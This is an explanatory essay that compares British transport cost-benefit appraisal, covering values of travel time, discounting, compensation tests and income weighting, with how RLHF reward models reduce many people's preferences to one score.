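# Lessons from public project appraisal for AI objectives that aggregate many people's preferences

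## Public appraisal and AI objectives built from preferences

Public project appraisal, or cost-benefit analysis, estimates a project's costs and benefits in money before a government decides on it. Jules Dupuit, a French state engineer responsible for roads and bridges, worked out much of the method in the 1840s. The United States made it compulsory for flood-control projects in 1936, and the OECD, the United Nations and the World Bank adopted it around 1970. Carl Koopmans and Niek Mouter tell this history in a chapter of Mouter's *Standard Transport Appraisal Methods* (2020). They write that most Western countries now have official guidelines for appraisal, and that cost-benefit analysis is the most widely used tool for judging transport projects.

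More recently, AI developers have begun doing something similar. They ask many people to judge a system's outputs, fit a single score to the judgements, and train the system to raise that score. Both methods reduce many people's preferences to one number. Economists have argued for decades over what is obscured when that number is an amount of money. Their best-known complaint is that richer people can pay more for what they want, so their preferences count for more unless someone corrects for it.

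### A small bypass

British government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) when they plan significant public spending. Their analysts establish what the government wants to achieve, draw up a long list of ways to achieve it, cut that to a short list, and compare the shortlisted options with "business as usual", which is what would happen if the government did nothing new. Suppose one shortlisted option is a bypass around a market town. The quantities and prices below are invented round numbers, but the discount rates are official.

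The analyst begins with quantities. A traffic model produces one forecast with the road and one without, and the analyst counts only the difference. Here the road saves travellers 300,000 hours a year and prevents one death every five years. Noise falls at 1,000 homes on the old main road and rises at 200 homes near the new one. The engineers expect to build the road for £50 million, but the analyst enters £60 million because planners have a long record of underestimating costs and HM Treasury requires a correction.

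Each quantity then needs a price. For land, labour and asphalt, the analyst can start from market prices. A quieter street has no market price, so the analyst needs other evidence of *willingness to pay*, the most money a person would give up to get a benefit. Researchers infer it from behaviour, for instance from how much more buyers pay for a house near a park, or they ask people in surveys. HM Treasury considers surveys less reliable and tells analysts to use them only where good evidence from behaviour is missing. Yet the most important price, the *value of time*, comes from a survey. It is the money a traveller would give up to save an hour of travel. According to the Department for Transport's *Transport Appraisal Review* (2026), written by an independent panel, British appraisers value commuting and leisure trips using a national average drawn from survey data, which they apply to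 every traveller on every mode.

If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would pay £2 million in total. Together they could expect one fewer death. That £2 million is the *value of a statistical life*. It prices small changes in risk for people nobody can identify in advance. HM Treasury, which prefers the name "value of a prevented fatality", warns that it is not the value of a life.

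| Item | Change each year | Price | Value each year | Present value, 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 300,000 hours saved | £10 an hour | £3.0m | £76m |
| Accidents | 0.2 deaths avoided | £2m a death | £0.4m | £16m |
| Noise | 800 fewer noisy homes, net | £250 a home | £0.2m | £5m |
| All benefits | | | £3.6m | £97m |
| Building cost | | | | £60m |

In the last column, appraisers have discounted later benefits because people generally prefer to have good things sooner. Without discounting, sixty years of benefits at £3.6 million a year would come to £216 million. To discount a benefit that arrives in year *t*, appraisers divide it by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the discount rate. HM Treasury sets *r* at 3.5% for the first thirty years and 3% for the next forty-five, so £1,000 five years from now counts as £842. The rate for effects on life and health is lower,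 at 1.5%, on the argument that an extra year of life does not lose value as people grow richer.

These rates matter a good deal when appraising a road. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to the Treasury, recommended 3% for the first thirty years and 2.5% after that, with no separate rate for health. At those rates, the bypass's time savings would be worth £85 million instead of £76 million, although drivers would save the same amount of time. The Department for Transport has announced revisions for December 2026, including changes to the discount rates, on the page for its *TAG data book* (2018), a regularly updated list of official values.

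The *net benefit* is total benefits minus total costs, here £97 million minus £60 million, or £37 million. The *benefit-cost ratio* is total benefits divided by total costs, here about 1.6. The ratio is less stable because it depends on whether the analyst counts a harm as a cost or as a reduction in benefits. For example, subtracting the extra noise near the new road from the benefits, as above, gives a different ratio from adding it to the costs, although the net benefit is the same.

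Some effects are left out of the total. The panel lists air quality, noise and greenhouse gases as the environmental effects that British transport appraisers price. The appraisers describe landscape, biodiversity, historic buildings and several others in words, on a qualitative scale. If the bypass cuts across a water meadow, a summary reports the effect on the meadow beside the £37 million, but the figure doesn't change.

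### How much rides on travel time

In the invented example, time savings make up a little under four fifths of the benefits, about the same share as in British road schemes of the past. *The Value of Travel Time Savings in Evaluation*, by Mackie, Jara-Díaz and Fowkes, put the share in 2001 at around 80 per cent of the monetised benefits of major road schemes. Appraisers have since added other benefits, such as the productivity gains that come when firms and workers can reach each other more easily, but the 2026 panel still placed travel time at the core of many appraisals.

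So the case for a road can depend on one price. If everything else is held fixed, the bypass breaks even when an hour is worth just over £5, and its estimated benefits to society exceed its costs only if an hour is worth more than that. HM Treasury calls such a break-even figure a switching value and requires analysts to calculate them for their preferred option.

Many people depend on these prices. The Department for Transport's *Appraisal, Modelling and Evaluation Strategy* (2026) describes how local, regional and national decision makers, scheme promoters and their consultants all work from the same transport guidance. Over the next five years, the department plans a new national study of travel time and, with other ministries, another on the values of life and health. Officials in Britain, Chile and the Netherlands use an appraisal to help decide whether to fund a particular project,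 while planners in Sweden and Norway use appraisals to rank large numbers of projects against a fixed budget.

### Training an AI system on people's judgements

Nobody can fully describe what makes a chatbot's answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, relies on this ability. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the standard three-stage procedure in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field.

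Developers first show people a prompt (a question or request to the system) with two possible responses, and record which response each person prefers. They then fit a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They choose the scores so that the gap between two responses predicts how people will choose between them. In the usual formula,

share of people who prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

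If two responses have equal scores, the predicted split is even. If 70% of people prefer response A, the score gap that best fits that pair alone is about 0.85. Finally, the developers train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In this stage, the reward model replaces the people who made the comparisons, and it scores millions of responses that none of them saw.

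Whether this amounts to adding up preferences depends on why people disagree. If the 30% who chose B simply misread it, the reward model has averaged out some noise, much as a surveyor averages repeated measurements. If they chose B because they have different views about how blunt a chatbot should be with someone in distress, there is no true answer to estimate, and a single score imposes one way of settling the dispute. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard methods treat the people who judge as interchangeable and their conflicts as error. Training a system on a written list of principles raises the same problem, because someone has to choose the principles and decide which takes priority when two conflict.

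### Four choices in common

Anyone designing a public project appraisal or an AI training objective that aggregates people's preferences has to choose the unit, the rule for adding, the weights, and who and what counts, but few designers make all four choices deliberately.

Economists call the unit used to measure gains and losses the *numeraire*. Appraisers use pounds, though they could express the same gains in hours or years of life. A reward model's score has no such everyday meaning. Adding ten to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The difference between two responses' scores can be used to estimate what share of people prefer each one, but not how much the people who preferred the less popular response would mind getting the other.

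A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns a list of individual wellbeing levels into one ranking of outcomes. A utilitarian adds up the levels, a prioritarian cares most about the effect on the worst off, and an egalitarian cares most about how equal the result is. Koopmans and Mouter doubt that anyone could prove one of these conceptions superior to the others. Appraisers mostly avoid the question by adding up gains and losses in pounds, arguing that the winners from a project with a positive total could compensate the losers, even if they never do. In RLHF, the rule for combining people's preferences is implicit in the fitting procedure, and under idealised conditions it is equivalent to an old voting rule.

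Income enters through the weights. The *marginal utility of income* is how much one more pound adds to a person's wellbeing, and economists assume that it falls as income rises. Suppose two commuters equally hate the queue at the old crossroads, but one has a high salary and would pay £20 to be spared an hour of it, while the other would pay £5. Adding these amounts unadjusted is itself a choice of weights, and it counts the first commuter's hour four times as much as the second's. An analyst who values both hours at a national average of £10 removes that difference, at least for time. The standard RLHF formula doesn't include income. It counts each comparison once, so a person who judges a thousand pairs has far more influence than one who judges ten.

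The last issue is *standing*, which means having one's gains and losses counted in the total. HM Treasury gives standing to residents of the United Kingdom but not to visitors or people who might move there later, though it makes an exception for recipients of overseas aid. Animals count only as far as people value them. Appraisers must also decide which effects to count, as with the water meadow. In RLHF, a small sample of people makes the comparisons, and developers rely on the fitted scores to carry over to a much larger population of users. Someone who is affected by the chatbot's answers but was never in the sample counts only if the people in it happen to share or consider that person's interests.

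### Who acts on the number

Despite these similarities, the two numbers are used very differently. Officials and ministers can overrule an appraisal, and often do. HM Treasury forbids analysts to reject a proposal merely because its benefit-cost ratio falls below some threshold, and allows that a scheme with a ratio under one may still be worth the money. Most statistical studies that Koopmans and Mouter review found no significant relation between the monetised results of appraisals and what politicians later built. The clearest exception was the Swedish Transport Administration, whose own selection of projects seemed to follow the results closely. In interviews, politicians treated an appraisal as one consideration among several, or as a way to support their arguments. Some gave it little weight because they rejected its premises, including that a pound counts the same whether the person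 is rich or poor.

A minister reviews each road project after it is scored, but nobody reviews each answer a trained system gives. Developers can test the finished system and withhold it, but only as a whole. In the idealised version of the last training stage, the odds of the system giving response A over response B are its original odds multiplied by e^(β × score gap), where β controls how hard the developers push towards high scores. Suppose the two responses started out equally likely and people preferred A by 70 to 30. With β at 1, the system gives A 70% of the time, matching people's choices. With β at 5, the odds become about 69 to 1, so the system almost never gives the response that 30% of people preferred. Halpern and colleagues warn that small errors in the scores can grow in the same way.

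## How travellers' choices become a money value of time

The case for the bypass depended on the example's assumption that an hour of travellers' time is worth £10. Time has no market price, so researchers infer its value from choices in which travellers can pay more to arrive sooner.

### From choices to a price

Suppose researchers offer a large group of commuters two trips that differ only in time and cost. The fast trip saves 15 minutes. When it costs £2 more than the slow one, 57% of the commuters take it, and when it costs £4 more, 29% do. (These figures are invented.)

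To turn the shares into a price, the researchers fit a *random-utility model*. They assume that each trip has a utility, meaning how attractive it is to the traveller overall, and that the traveller takes the trip with the higher utility:

utility = scale × (b_time × minutes + b_cost × pounds) + noise

Both b_time and b_cost are negative, because people dislike long trips and expensive ones. The noise covers whatever the researchers cannot observe, such as a misread question or a dislike of one particular station. The scale measures how consistently people choose by time and cost, so a larger scale means that noise changes fewer choices. A convenient assumption about the noise's distribution makes this the *logit* model. Its formula is the one AI developers use to fit a reward model, except that the gap is now the utility of the fast trip minus that of the slow one, leaving out the noise.

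The researchers then work backwards. A share of 57% corresponds to a gap of about 0.3, and 29% to a gap of about −0.9, so adding £2 to the fast trip's price lowered its utility by 1.2 units, or 0.6 per pound. At the lower price, the fast trip still cost £2 more than the slow one, which lowered its utility by 1.2 units, but it was ahead by 0.3. The 15 minutes it saved must therefore have been worth 1.5 units, or 0.1 per minute. Dividing 0.1 by 0.6, which is the ratio b_time / b_cost, gives a value of a sixth of a pound per minute, or £10 per hour. In a real study, no pair of numbers fits thousands of choices perfectly, so a computer searches for the pair that makes the observed choices most probable.

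Now take a second group of commuters who choose more consistently.

| Extra cost of the fast trip | First group taking it | Second group taking it |
|---|---|---|
| £2.00 | 57% | 71% |
| £2.50 | 50% | 50% |
| £4.00 | 29% | 6% |

The same arithmetic gives the second group 0.3 a minute and 1.8 a pound. Both numbers are three times as large as before because the scale is, but their ratio is still £10 an hour. Both groups split evenly when the fast trip costs £2.50 more, which is the value of 15 minutes at that rate. Researchers observe only the products of the scale with b_time and b_cost, never the scale itself. The scale cancels when they divide the time product by the cost product, which requires a cost term in the model.

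This happened in the most recent British national study. Telephone and online respondents differed in scale, but *New appraisal values of travel time saving and reliability in Great Britain* (Batley, Bates and colleagues, 2017) found no significant difference in their values of time.

### Hurried or rich

A traveller has 24 hours in a day and a limited budget, and could spend any minute or pound on something else. The value of time is therefore the marginal utility of time divided by the marginal utility of income. *Updating the Value of Travel Time* (Dekker, Batley and colleagues, 2025), a scoping study for the Department for Transport, divides the marginal utility of time into two parts: what the traveller would otherwise do with the time, and how pleasant or useful the time on board is. Saving a minute is worth more on a crowded bus, for example, than in a seat with a table.

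Suppose one of the commuters who would pay £10 an hour now has to collect her child from a nursery that closes at six. If this makes each minute matter twice as much to her, she would pay £20 an hour. A richer commuter would also pay £20 an hour if a minute mattered as much to him as it did to her before, but a pound mattered half as much.

Researchers can't tell the hurried commuter from the rich one by their choices alone. Ignoring the minus signs, the hurried commuter has a b_time of 0.2 and a b_cost of 0.6, and the rich one has 0.1 and 0.3. But if the rich commuter chooses twice as consistently, the scale doubles both of those last numbers, and the two commuters take the fast trip equally often at every price. Researchers need other information to distinguish them, starting with income.

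### The 2014/15 study

In the 1960s, British researchers began estimating the value of travel time from real choices, mostly between ways of getting to work. *Values of Travel Time Savings in the UK* (Mackie, Wardman and colleagues, 2003) reports that by the 1980s the government wanted evidence on other trips, but places where travellers faced a real choice between time and money were difficult and expensive to find. Researchers therefore turned to *stated preference* surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical trips.

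The 2014/15 study, which the engineering firm Arup ran with the University of Leeds and the research company Accent, was of this kind. The team completed 8,623 interviews with members of the public in late 2014. Interviewers recruited most participants at places such as stations, bus stops and motorway service areas, and usually sent them a link to an online survey. Each person described a recent trip and then made fifteen choices between pairs or small sets of trips. The official values come from the first five choices, which involved only time and cost, at levels close to those of the trip they had described. The other ten added unreliable journey times, crowding, traffic and similar features.

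The team's model was more elaborate than the one above. It let the value of time vary with the traveller and the trip, and it multiplied utility by the noise instead of adding the two, because choices about long trips are noisier than choices about short ones. According to Dekker and colleagues, models of this type fit the data better but tend to give lower values of time. The team acknowledged that its own model probably underestimated the value of time.

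| Purpose of trip | Previous official value, per hour | 2014/15 value, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting | £7.62 | £11.21 |
| Other non-work trips | £6.77 | £5.12 |
| Employer's business | £25.47 | £18.23 |

The old and new business figures are not quite comparable, because the old one was based on wages and the new one on what employees thought their employer would pay. The new figure also covers a wide range, from £8.31 for trips under 20 miles to £28.62 for trips of 100 miles or more. The 95% confidence intervals were wide too, at about 25% either side of the commuting and business values and about 60% either side of the value for other non-work trips, which could therefore be anywhere from £2 to £8.

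The value of time rose with income for every kind of trip except commuting by bus and by "other public transport", meaning trams, light rail and the London Underground. How steeply it rose is less certain. Economists measure this with an *elasticity*. An elasticity of 1 means that a person with 10% more income would pay 10% more to save an hour. Dekker and colleagues report that the last two British studies found elasticities significantly below 1, which would mean that the amount people pay to save time rises with income, but less than proportionally.

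Those estimates may be too low. Surveys ask for income in wide bands, many people decline to answer, and few surveys account for benefits. Tjiong and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the 2014/15 answers, allowing for taxes and benefits, and got an elasticity closer to 1. Suppose one household earns twice as much as another but has only 50% more to spend after taxes and benefits, and would pay 50% more to save an hour. The elasticity is about 0.6 measured against earnings, but 1 measured against spendable income. Dekker and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the exact figures. The Department for Transport assumes an elasticity of 1 when it raises the official values each year in line with income growth, but whether values should differ between rich and poor travellers is a separate question.

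### Making the answers represent national travel

People stopped at a motorway service area are usually on long journeys, whereas 80% of the trips in the National Travel Survey, the government's record of how people travel, cover less than 10 miles. So the team did not simply average its respondents' values. It applied the fitted model to each motorised trip that people over 16 had recorded in the National Travel Survey from 2010 to 2012, predicting a value of time from the traveller's income, the trip's cost and so on. Then it took a weighted average:

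national value = sum of (weight × value of time) over all trips / sum of weights

The weight has two parts. The first corrects for the kinds of people and trips that are over- or under-represented in the National Travel Survey. The second is the length of the trip, on the argument that a long trip uses more of the network and is more likely to benefit when the government improves some part of it. If there were only two trips, one of 5 miles with time valued at £6 an hour and one of 45 miles with time valued at £12 an hour, the plain average would be £9 an hour and the distance-weighted average would be £11.40.

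Batley and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of average after sorting trips by distance. But the official values for commuting and leisure are not sorted by distance, and Dekker and colleagues say that weighting by distance raises them. Norway and Germany don't weight by distance. Wealthier people travel further, so the weighting moves even a single national value somewhat towards what wealthier people would pay. The team also tried assigning every traveller an average income before taking the average, which lowered the commuting value to £10.03 and raised the value for other non-work trips to £5.49.

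### Gains, losses and small savings

In many surveys, people want more money to arrive ten minutes later than they would pay to arrive ten minutes earlier, as they do with other kinds of loss. If time had one price, the two amounts would be equal. The British team used De Borger and Fosgerau's (2008) method, which treats the two amounts as departures in opposite directions from one underlying value. If a commuter would pay £8 an hour to save time but wants £18 an hour to give it up, the underlying value is the geometric mean, √(8 × 18), or £12 an hour.

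The size of the saving is harder to deal with, because its effect can't be cancelled in the same way. Flügel (2014), in *Accounting for User Type and Mode Effects on the Value of Travel*, reports that in Norwegian data the value of time rises with the size of the saving, with an elasticity of about 0.2. At that elasticity, people value each minute of a two-minute saving over a quarter less than each minute of a ten-minute saving. The British team had to pick one size to calculate its official values and chose ten minutes, as researchers in Denmark and Sweden had done. Dekker and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and its effect on the values "non-trivial".

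This makes it hard to appraise a road like the bypass, which might save many drivers two minutes each. If people do care less about each minute of a small saving, an appraiser who uses the ten-minute value overstates the benefit. But people may simply be ignoring small differences when they compare two trips on a screen. Batley and colleagues accept that the survey itself could have caused both the size effect and the gap between gains and losses. The Dutch national study of 2022 looked for both and found that neither changed the value of time.

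### Stated choices and real ones

British drivers have little experience of paying to save time, since the country has only a few toll roads, bridges and tunnels. The survey described the cost of driving as the cost of fuel. A journey that takes longer normally burns more fuel, but drivers had to imagine a slower trip that burned less.

Some of the answers suggest that respondents did not think very hard about real travel. Congestion, crowding and the chance to work on the way had little or no effect on the value of time, and Batley and colleagues suggest that respondents may not have related the choices to their actual journeys. Also, 26% of respondents always chose the cheaper trip or always chose the faster one, compared with 7% in the Dutch study, which offered a wider range of prices. Such answers show only that a person's value of time is below the lowest price offered or above the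 highest.

Busy people are also less likely to answer surveys. Studies in the Netherlands and Norway found lower values of time among members of internet panels than among people recruited in other ways.

Real choices would be a useful check on stated ones. The British team tried this with rail passengers who could choose between train companies on the same route, such as Birmingham to London, but could not separate the value of time from a liking for one company. Later, Tsoleridis and colleagues (2022) used two weeks of satellite-tracked trips from people in Yorkshire and the Humber and found values similar to the official ones. Tabasi and colleagues (2023) compared real and stated choices in Sydney and found that real choices gave a somewhat higher value of driving time, though the margins of error largely overlapped. These results are encouraging, but each study covered only one region,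 and tracking data doesn't record what a trip cost. Dekker and colleagues consider the 2014/15 approach broadly sound and recommend that the next national study use tracked trips to check it.

### Separating the bus from its passengers

The 2014/15 British study found that, even after adjusting for income, a minute saved on the bus was worth about half as much to commuters as a minute saved in the car. For other non-work trips, the bus minute was worth about twice as much as the car minute. If comfort were the only cause of differences between modes, the researchers would expect the value of time to be highest on the bus, because people would pay most to shorten the least comfortable trip. They did not believe that comfort could explain the pattern they found, so they averaged the values for commuting and for other non-work trips across all modes.

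People choose how they travel, and those with less money or more time tend to choose slower, cheaper modes. A low value of time among bus passengers may therefore reflect who they are rather than what bus travel is like. The study asked bus passengers only about buses and drivers only about cars, so it could not separate the two effects.

Flügel shows how to do this with Norwegian survey data on private trips of over 100 km. The survey asked some people about both their usual mode and their next choice. The table compares drivers whose alternative was the bus with bus passengers whose alternative was the car.

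| | Value of time in a car | Value of time on a bus |
|---|---|---|
| Car users | €19.7 an hour | €17.0 an hour |
| Bus users | €15.4 an hour | €12.8 an hour |

A survey that asked each group only about its own mode would have found values of €19.7 an hour for car users and €12.8 for bus users, a gap of €6.9. But bus users would pay only €15.4 an hour to save time in a car, so €4.3 of the gap comes from differences between the people. Flügel calls this the *user effect*. The remaining €2.6 is the *mode effect*, the difference between the two modes for the same people. Bus users would pay more to save time in a car than on a bus, which suggests that sitting on a bus was more comfortable than driving on these long trips. The confidence intervals are wide, and a Danish study that did not separate long trips from short ones found the reverse.

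Researchers can disagree about how much of the difference in values between modes is due to income, even when they look at similar data. In Sweden, Börjesson and Eliasson (2019) also found lower values of time on buses than in cars. Adjusting for income changed the values little, so they concluded that income was not the main cause and that separate values for each mode were justified. Dekker and colleagues plotted the same Swedish values against the average income of each group of travellers and found a strong relationship even after the adjustment. They think the relationship probably still reflects who chooses which mode.

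For the next British study, they recommend adding at least 200 people for each combination of mode and purpose, and giving them a second set of time-and-cost choices about a mode they do not normally use. They prefer this to asking people to choose directly between a bus and a car, because many would pick their favourite mode at any price, which would reveal little about how they value time. Norwegian researchers tried something similar in their 2018/19 study but could not separate the two effects for some groups.

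Even if researchers could isolate the user effect, they still wouldn't know how much of it is due to income and how much to having time to spare. To find out, they would need accurate incomes for users of every mode, on both short and long trips, but the people who value their time most are the hardest to persuade to take part.

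## What adding up money assumes about people

The hurried commuter and the rich one would each pay £20 to save an hour. An appraiser who adds up willingness to pay enters £20 for both, even though the hour matters twice as much to the hurried commuter. In the 1930s, economists looked for a way to justify adding up money like this without knowing how much an hour or a pound matters to anyone.

### Kaldor, Hicks and the Corn Laws

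In 1846 the British Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept out cheap foreign grain. People who bought bread gained and landowners lost. The encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics* recounts Roy Harrod's 1938 argument that economists could call this a gain for the whole community only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Lionel Robbins had already denied that they had any scientific basis for doing so.

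Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need one. According to Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, Kaldor thought it was enough to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the losers. Whether the landlords should actually receive anything was "a political question".

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the older approach to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An investigator could ignore them and use his own thermometer, but Hicks thought this was a job for prophets and social reformers. Or he could combine the readings, as Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had tried to do. He would then need to weight them, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set of weights over another, even equal weights. He added that Marshall and Pigou had ignored the difference between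 what money is worth to the rich and to the poor, though by their own principles they should have counted it.

Kaldor's approach requires only that each person's scale of well-being be internally consistent, not that different people's scales be comparable. Under the *compensation test*, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers so that nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. The losers from the bypass are the taxpayers who fund it and the residents of the 200 homes that become noisier. On the appraiser's figures, the winners could compensate them all and have £37 million left.

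### When a change and its reversal both pass

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that the test can give contradictory results. His example, which Feldman describes, has two people, two goods, and a change that produces more of one good and less of the other. In a small version with bread and cheese, Adam prefers a loaf to a cheese and Eve prefers a cheese to a loaf, but both prefer one of each to two of the same.

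| | Adam has | Eve has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 loaves | 1 cheese |
| After the change | 1 loaf | 2 cheeses |

Eve gains from the change and Adam loses, but the change passes because Eve could give Adam one of her cheeses. He would then have one loaf and one cheese, which he prefers to his original two loaves, and she would have one cheese, as she did at the start.

Now suppose the government considers reversing it. Adam gains and Eve loses, but he could give her one of his two loaves. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to two cheeses, and he would have one loaf, as he did before the reversal. So the reversal passes too, and by this test each situation is better than the other.

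Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that the answer could still depend on how the goods were shared out. If Eve had already handed over her spare cheese, the change would pass Scitovsky's double test, even though the economy would contain the same loaves and cheeses. Samuelson wanted economists to compare every possible way of sharing the goods in both situations, and to approve a change only if the new situation did better in every comparison. Neither situation in the example meets that standard. It would probably also be hard to meet for a road that speeds up some people's journeys but takes away other people's quiet.

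### Money left over that nobody can spend

Appraisers add up amounts of money rather than working out how loaves and cheeses could be shared. For a winner, the usual amount is the most they could give up after the change and be no worse off than before. For a loser, it is the least that would make up for the loss. Economists call this amount the *compensating variation*. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that the winners may be unable to compensate the losers even when the winners' amounts add up to more than the losers'.

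Suppose a reform takes goods from Adam and gives them to Eve without producing anything new. Adam always spends three quarters of his money on bread, and Eve a quarter of hers.

| | Adam has | Eve has |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 90 loaves, 50 cheeses | 10 loaves, 50 cheeses |
| After the reform | 50 loaves, 10 cheeses | 50 loaves, 90 cheeses |

Eve is now the richer of the two and spends most of her money on cheese, so the price of a loaf falls from £1.67 to 60p while a cheese still costs £1. At the new prices, Adam's goods are worth £40 and Eve's £120. Adam would need £93 to be as well off as before. That is less than the £104 his old goods would now cost, because he could buy more bread and less cheese. Eve would need only £52. She could give up £68 and still be as well off as before, while Adam would need another £53, so the sum is positive, at £15.

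But Eve can't compensate Adam, because with £93 and £52 to spend, they would try to buy about 138 loaves between them, and there are only 100. The £15 appears only because the calculation holds the price of bread fixed, when it would rise if they both tried to buy more. The same calculation also gives a positive sum for reversing the reform.

Feldman reports that Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson later found that this usually happens. When an economy moves from one efficient position to another, the sum is never negative, and it is generally positive if relative prices change and people respond by buying different things. Adding up money is therefore even less reliable than the compensation test it stands in for.

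For most roads this is probably a small worry. The sums are consistent if relative prices stay the same, which cost-benefit studies normally assume, and a single bypass will hardly affect the price of bread. The assumption is harder to defend for a new railway that raises rents across a city, or for the repeal of the Corn Laws, which was meant to change prices.

### Compensation nobody pays

Even when the test is consistent, a project can pass without the losers being compensated. In The Regulatory Review's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Social Welfare Functions*, the legal scholar Matthew Adler calls this the deepest objection. The test is unnecessary if the government does compensate the losers, because anyone can then check directly that nobody is worse off. Adler doesn't think the mere possibility of compensation justifies a project when the losers get none. Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal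 Utility in Economics*, argues that anyone who calls such a project an improvement is still comparing one person's gain with another's loss, only less openly.

Hicks knew that governments often failed to compensate people who lost from their policies. Economic progress, he wrote, had accumulated "a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He did not think losers should always be compensated, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a measure, such as a tax change, that would roughly undo its effect on who has what. Economists should also count any damage from the taxes, and Hicks expected that many reforms with small gains would then fail his test. Appraisers kept the test but mostly left out the offsetting measure.

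One reply is that gains and losses even out. A family that loses from this year's road may gain from next year's hospital, and if every project produces more than it costs, everyone should come out ahead eventually. Railton (1990), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare*, examines what this reply assumes. If the benefits and burdens of policies fell on people at random, approving only projects that pass the test would tend to raise the expected wellbeing of every position in society. A utilitarian could accept that, and so could people choosing a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. But Railton doubts that benefits and burdens fall so randomly, and nothing in the test limits how far inequality can grow.

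Even if projects were proposed at random, gains and losses would not even out across people, because the test itself selects among the proposals. Suppose a rich town and a poor town would benefit equally from a bypass that costs the same to build in each. If appraisers use what each town's residents would pay, the rich town's road may pass and the poor town's fail. Acland and Greenberg (2023) argue in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* that this advantage to the wealthy accumulates over many decisions rather than evening out.

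Another reply is that governments can build whatever produces the most value and then share the gains through taxes and benefits. This could answer the objection if governments did share the gains, but a project can pass the test whether or not they do.

### The weights inside an unweighted sum

Many people read a project's net benefit as a measure of how much better off it makes society. On that reading, a little algebra gives the weights an appraiser applies by adding up pounds.

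Let MU_i be person *i*'s marginal utility of income. For a small gain or loss,

change in wellbeing of person i = MU_i × gain in pounds of person i

Dividing by MU_i and adding up over everyone gives

sum of gains in pounds = sum of (1 / MU_i) × change in wellbeing of person i

So adding up pounds is the same as adding up changes in wellbeing after multiplying each by 1/MU_i. Since MU_i falls as income rises, changes in richer people's wellbeing get more weight. Batley (2026) derives the same result in *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for the Department for Transport.

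To calculate the weights, economists usually assume that MU_i is proportional to income to the power −mu. Here mu, the *elasticity of marginal utility*, measures how fast the value of a pound falls as income rises. The British government has used 1.3. With that value, the weight 1/MU_i is proportional to income to the power 1.3, so someone with twice another person's income gets about 2.5 times the weight per unit of wellbeing, and someone with four times the income gets about 6 times the weight.

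One commuter would pay £20 to avoid an hour in a queue, and another, with a quarter of the income, would pay £5. A pound adds about six times as much to the poorer commuter's wellbeing, so her £5 represents about as much wellbeing as £30 would for the richer one. Adding up what they would pay gives her hour a quarter of the weight of the richer commuter's, even though avoiding the queue adds about half as much again to her wellbeing.

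Someone who rejects all comparisons between people can reject this derivation too, since it measures everyone's wellbeing on the same scale. But they can then no longer claim that a positive total means a gain in overall wellbeing, only that the winners would pay more than the losers would need in compensation. Acland and Greenberg accept that an appraiser who wants to know only whether this is true should leave the pounds unweighted. An appraiser who wants to measure wellbeing has to correct for income by multiplying each person's pounds by an explicit distributional weight.

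They also admit that comparing individuals is difficult. Two anglers with the same income and tastes might pay the same for a fishing trip, but one might enjoy it more. They argue that for policy, it is enough that rich and poor groups contain the same mix of people who are easy and hard to please. Nobody can test this assumption without already being able to compare wellbeing. It still seems easier to accept than the assumption behind the unweighted sum, that a pound adds as much to a rich person's wellbeing as to a poor person's.

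### A rough proxy

In *New Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2006), Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defended the unweighted sum as a rough guide to overall wellbeing. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, but the amounts people would pay contain some information about what they care about. In his later article, Adler writes that for the unweighted sum to be a reasonable proxy for a utilitarian total, income and whatever else affects people's wellbeing must be distributed the same way among the winners as among the losers.

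Acland and Greenberg reply that a measure which consistently errs against one group is not an acceptable approximation. They imagine a policy that gives a corporate attorney $100 and costs a custodian $90. The net gain is $10, but few people would say that society is better off by roughly that amount.

The proxy's accuracy depends on the size of the surplus as well as on incomes. With mu at 1.3, the attorney's policy lowers total wellbeing once the attorney's income is about 8% higher than the custodian's. The bypass can tolerate a larger income gap because its benefits are 1.6 times its costs. If everyone who gained from it had the same income, and everyone who bore the costs had the same lower income, the gap would have to reach about 45% before the road lowered total wellbeing. Gaps of that size are common, but most roads have both rich and poor people among those who gain and those who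 bear the costs. The defence is therefore fairly good for a road with mixed traffic that general taxes pay for, and poor for an airport link that runs past cheap housing.

Wealth is more unequal than income. In an example based on American data, Bar-Gill's *Willingness to Pay* compares a person at the seventieth percentile of wealth with one at the thirtieth. Neither is especially rich or destitute, but the first has 14.7 times as much wealth. If willingness to pay depends on what people own as well as what they earn, the distortion may be larger than income differences alone would produce.

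### Harsanyi's theorem

Kaldor and Hicks tried to avoid adding up wellbeing. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) argued from three assumptions that anyone judging on behalf of society should add it up.

- Each individual's preferences between risky options follow expected utility theory. This means that an economist can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the option with the higher average utility, counting each outcome in proportion to its probability.
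- The preferences of the planner, who judges for society, follow the same theory.
- If every individual is indifferent between two options, the planner is indifferent too.

From these assumptions it follows, in the form that Mongin (1994) gives, that

planner's utility = a_1 × u_1 + a_2 × u_2 + … + b

where u_1, u_2 and so on are the individuals' utilities, a_1, a_2 and so on are fixed weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

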